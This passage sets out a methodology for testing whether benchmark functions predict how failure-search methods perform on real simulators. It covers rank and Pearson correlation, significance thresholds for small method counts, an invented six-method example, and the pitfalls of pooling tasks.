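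The organizers would next generate benchmark functions that match each simulator in the number of influential inputs, the sizes of the failure regions, the noise and the share of invalid runs. They should also include some plain functions without noise or invalid runs. If the matched functions predict simulator recall no better than the plain ones, the extra realism isn't worth adding.

The study should compare about 12 methods, with fixed settings and equal budgets. These should include random sampling, a Sobol sequence and a few methods known to fail on test functions, since only those can show whether failure on test functions predicts failure on real problems. If each method makes 20 searches of 1,000 runs, one simulator needs 240,000 runs, or about 33 hours on 20 machines.

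The analysis can borrow from robotics, where researchers often ask whether success in simulation predicts success in reality. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. For n methods without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Here is an invented example with six methods:

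| Method | Benchmark recall | Simulator recall | Benchmark rank | Simulator rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 95% | 62% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 90% | 45% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 80% | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 60% | 30% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 40% | 20% | 6 | 6 |

The sum of d² is 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. The Pearson correlation is even higher, at 0.96, although recall drops by an average of 33 percentage points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) says that Pearson correlation captures how well the scores themselves match. But it can miss a large drop, as in this example, so the study should also report the average difference in recall.

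With six methods, 0.89 is the lowest rank correlation that is significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test. Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways. One order matches the benchmark perfectly, five differ by swapping one pair of neighbors, and six differ by swapping two separate pairs. A correlation of 0.89 or more would therefore occur by chance in 12 of 720 cases, or 3.3 percent of the time if equally strong negative correlations are included. The next possible value, 0.83, fails the test because a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance more than 5 percent of the time.

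The threshold falls as more methods take part:

| Methods compared | Rank correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 |

A small study can easily miss a useful relationship. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of six methods would reach the threshold only about one time in eight, and a study of 12 about half the time. Even an observed correlation of 0.89 from six methods would be compatible with a true correlation as low as about 0.2. Running each method a hundred times would make its average recall more precise but wouldn't change these limits. Adding six variants of the same method wouldn't help much either, because their recall would tend to rise and fall together.

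The study should calculate a separate correlation for each simulator and then average them, rather than pool different tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, calculates correlations over all 16 combinations of method and task because it has only four methods for each task, which makes rank statistics unstable. Such a pooled correlation can be high just because some tasks are hard both in simulation and in reality. If every method finds about 90 percent of the failure regions on an easy pair of problems and about 20 percent on a hard pair, the pooled correlation will be close to 1 even if the order of the methods within each pair is random.

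Rank correlation also gives all ordering mistakes the same weight, although swapping two methods whose recall differs by 30 points matters much more than swapping two that differ by one. A robotics measure called mean maximum rank violation accounts for the size of the difference. For each method, the evaluator finds every other method that the benchmark ranks in the wrong order relative to it and records the largest difference in simulator recall. The score is the average of these differences. In the example it is (2 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0)/6, or 2.3 percentage points, so choosing a method by its benchmark rank would lose little recall.

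The organizers should also compare the rankings from different simulators. If the rankings from two driving simulators had a correlation of only 0.7, a benchmark that reached 0.65 with each would predict either simulator's ranking almost as well as the other simulator would.
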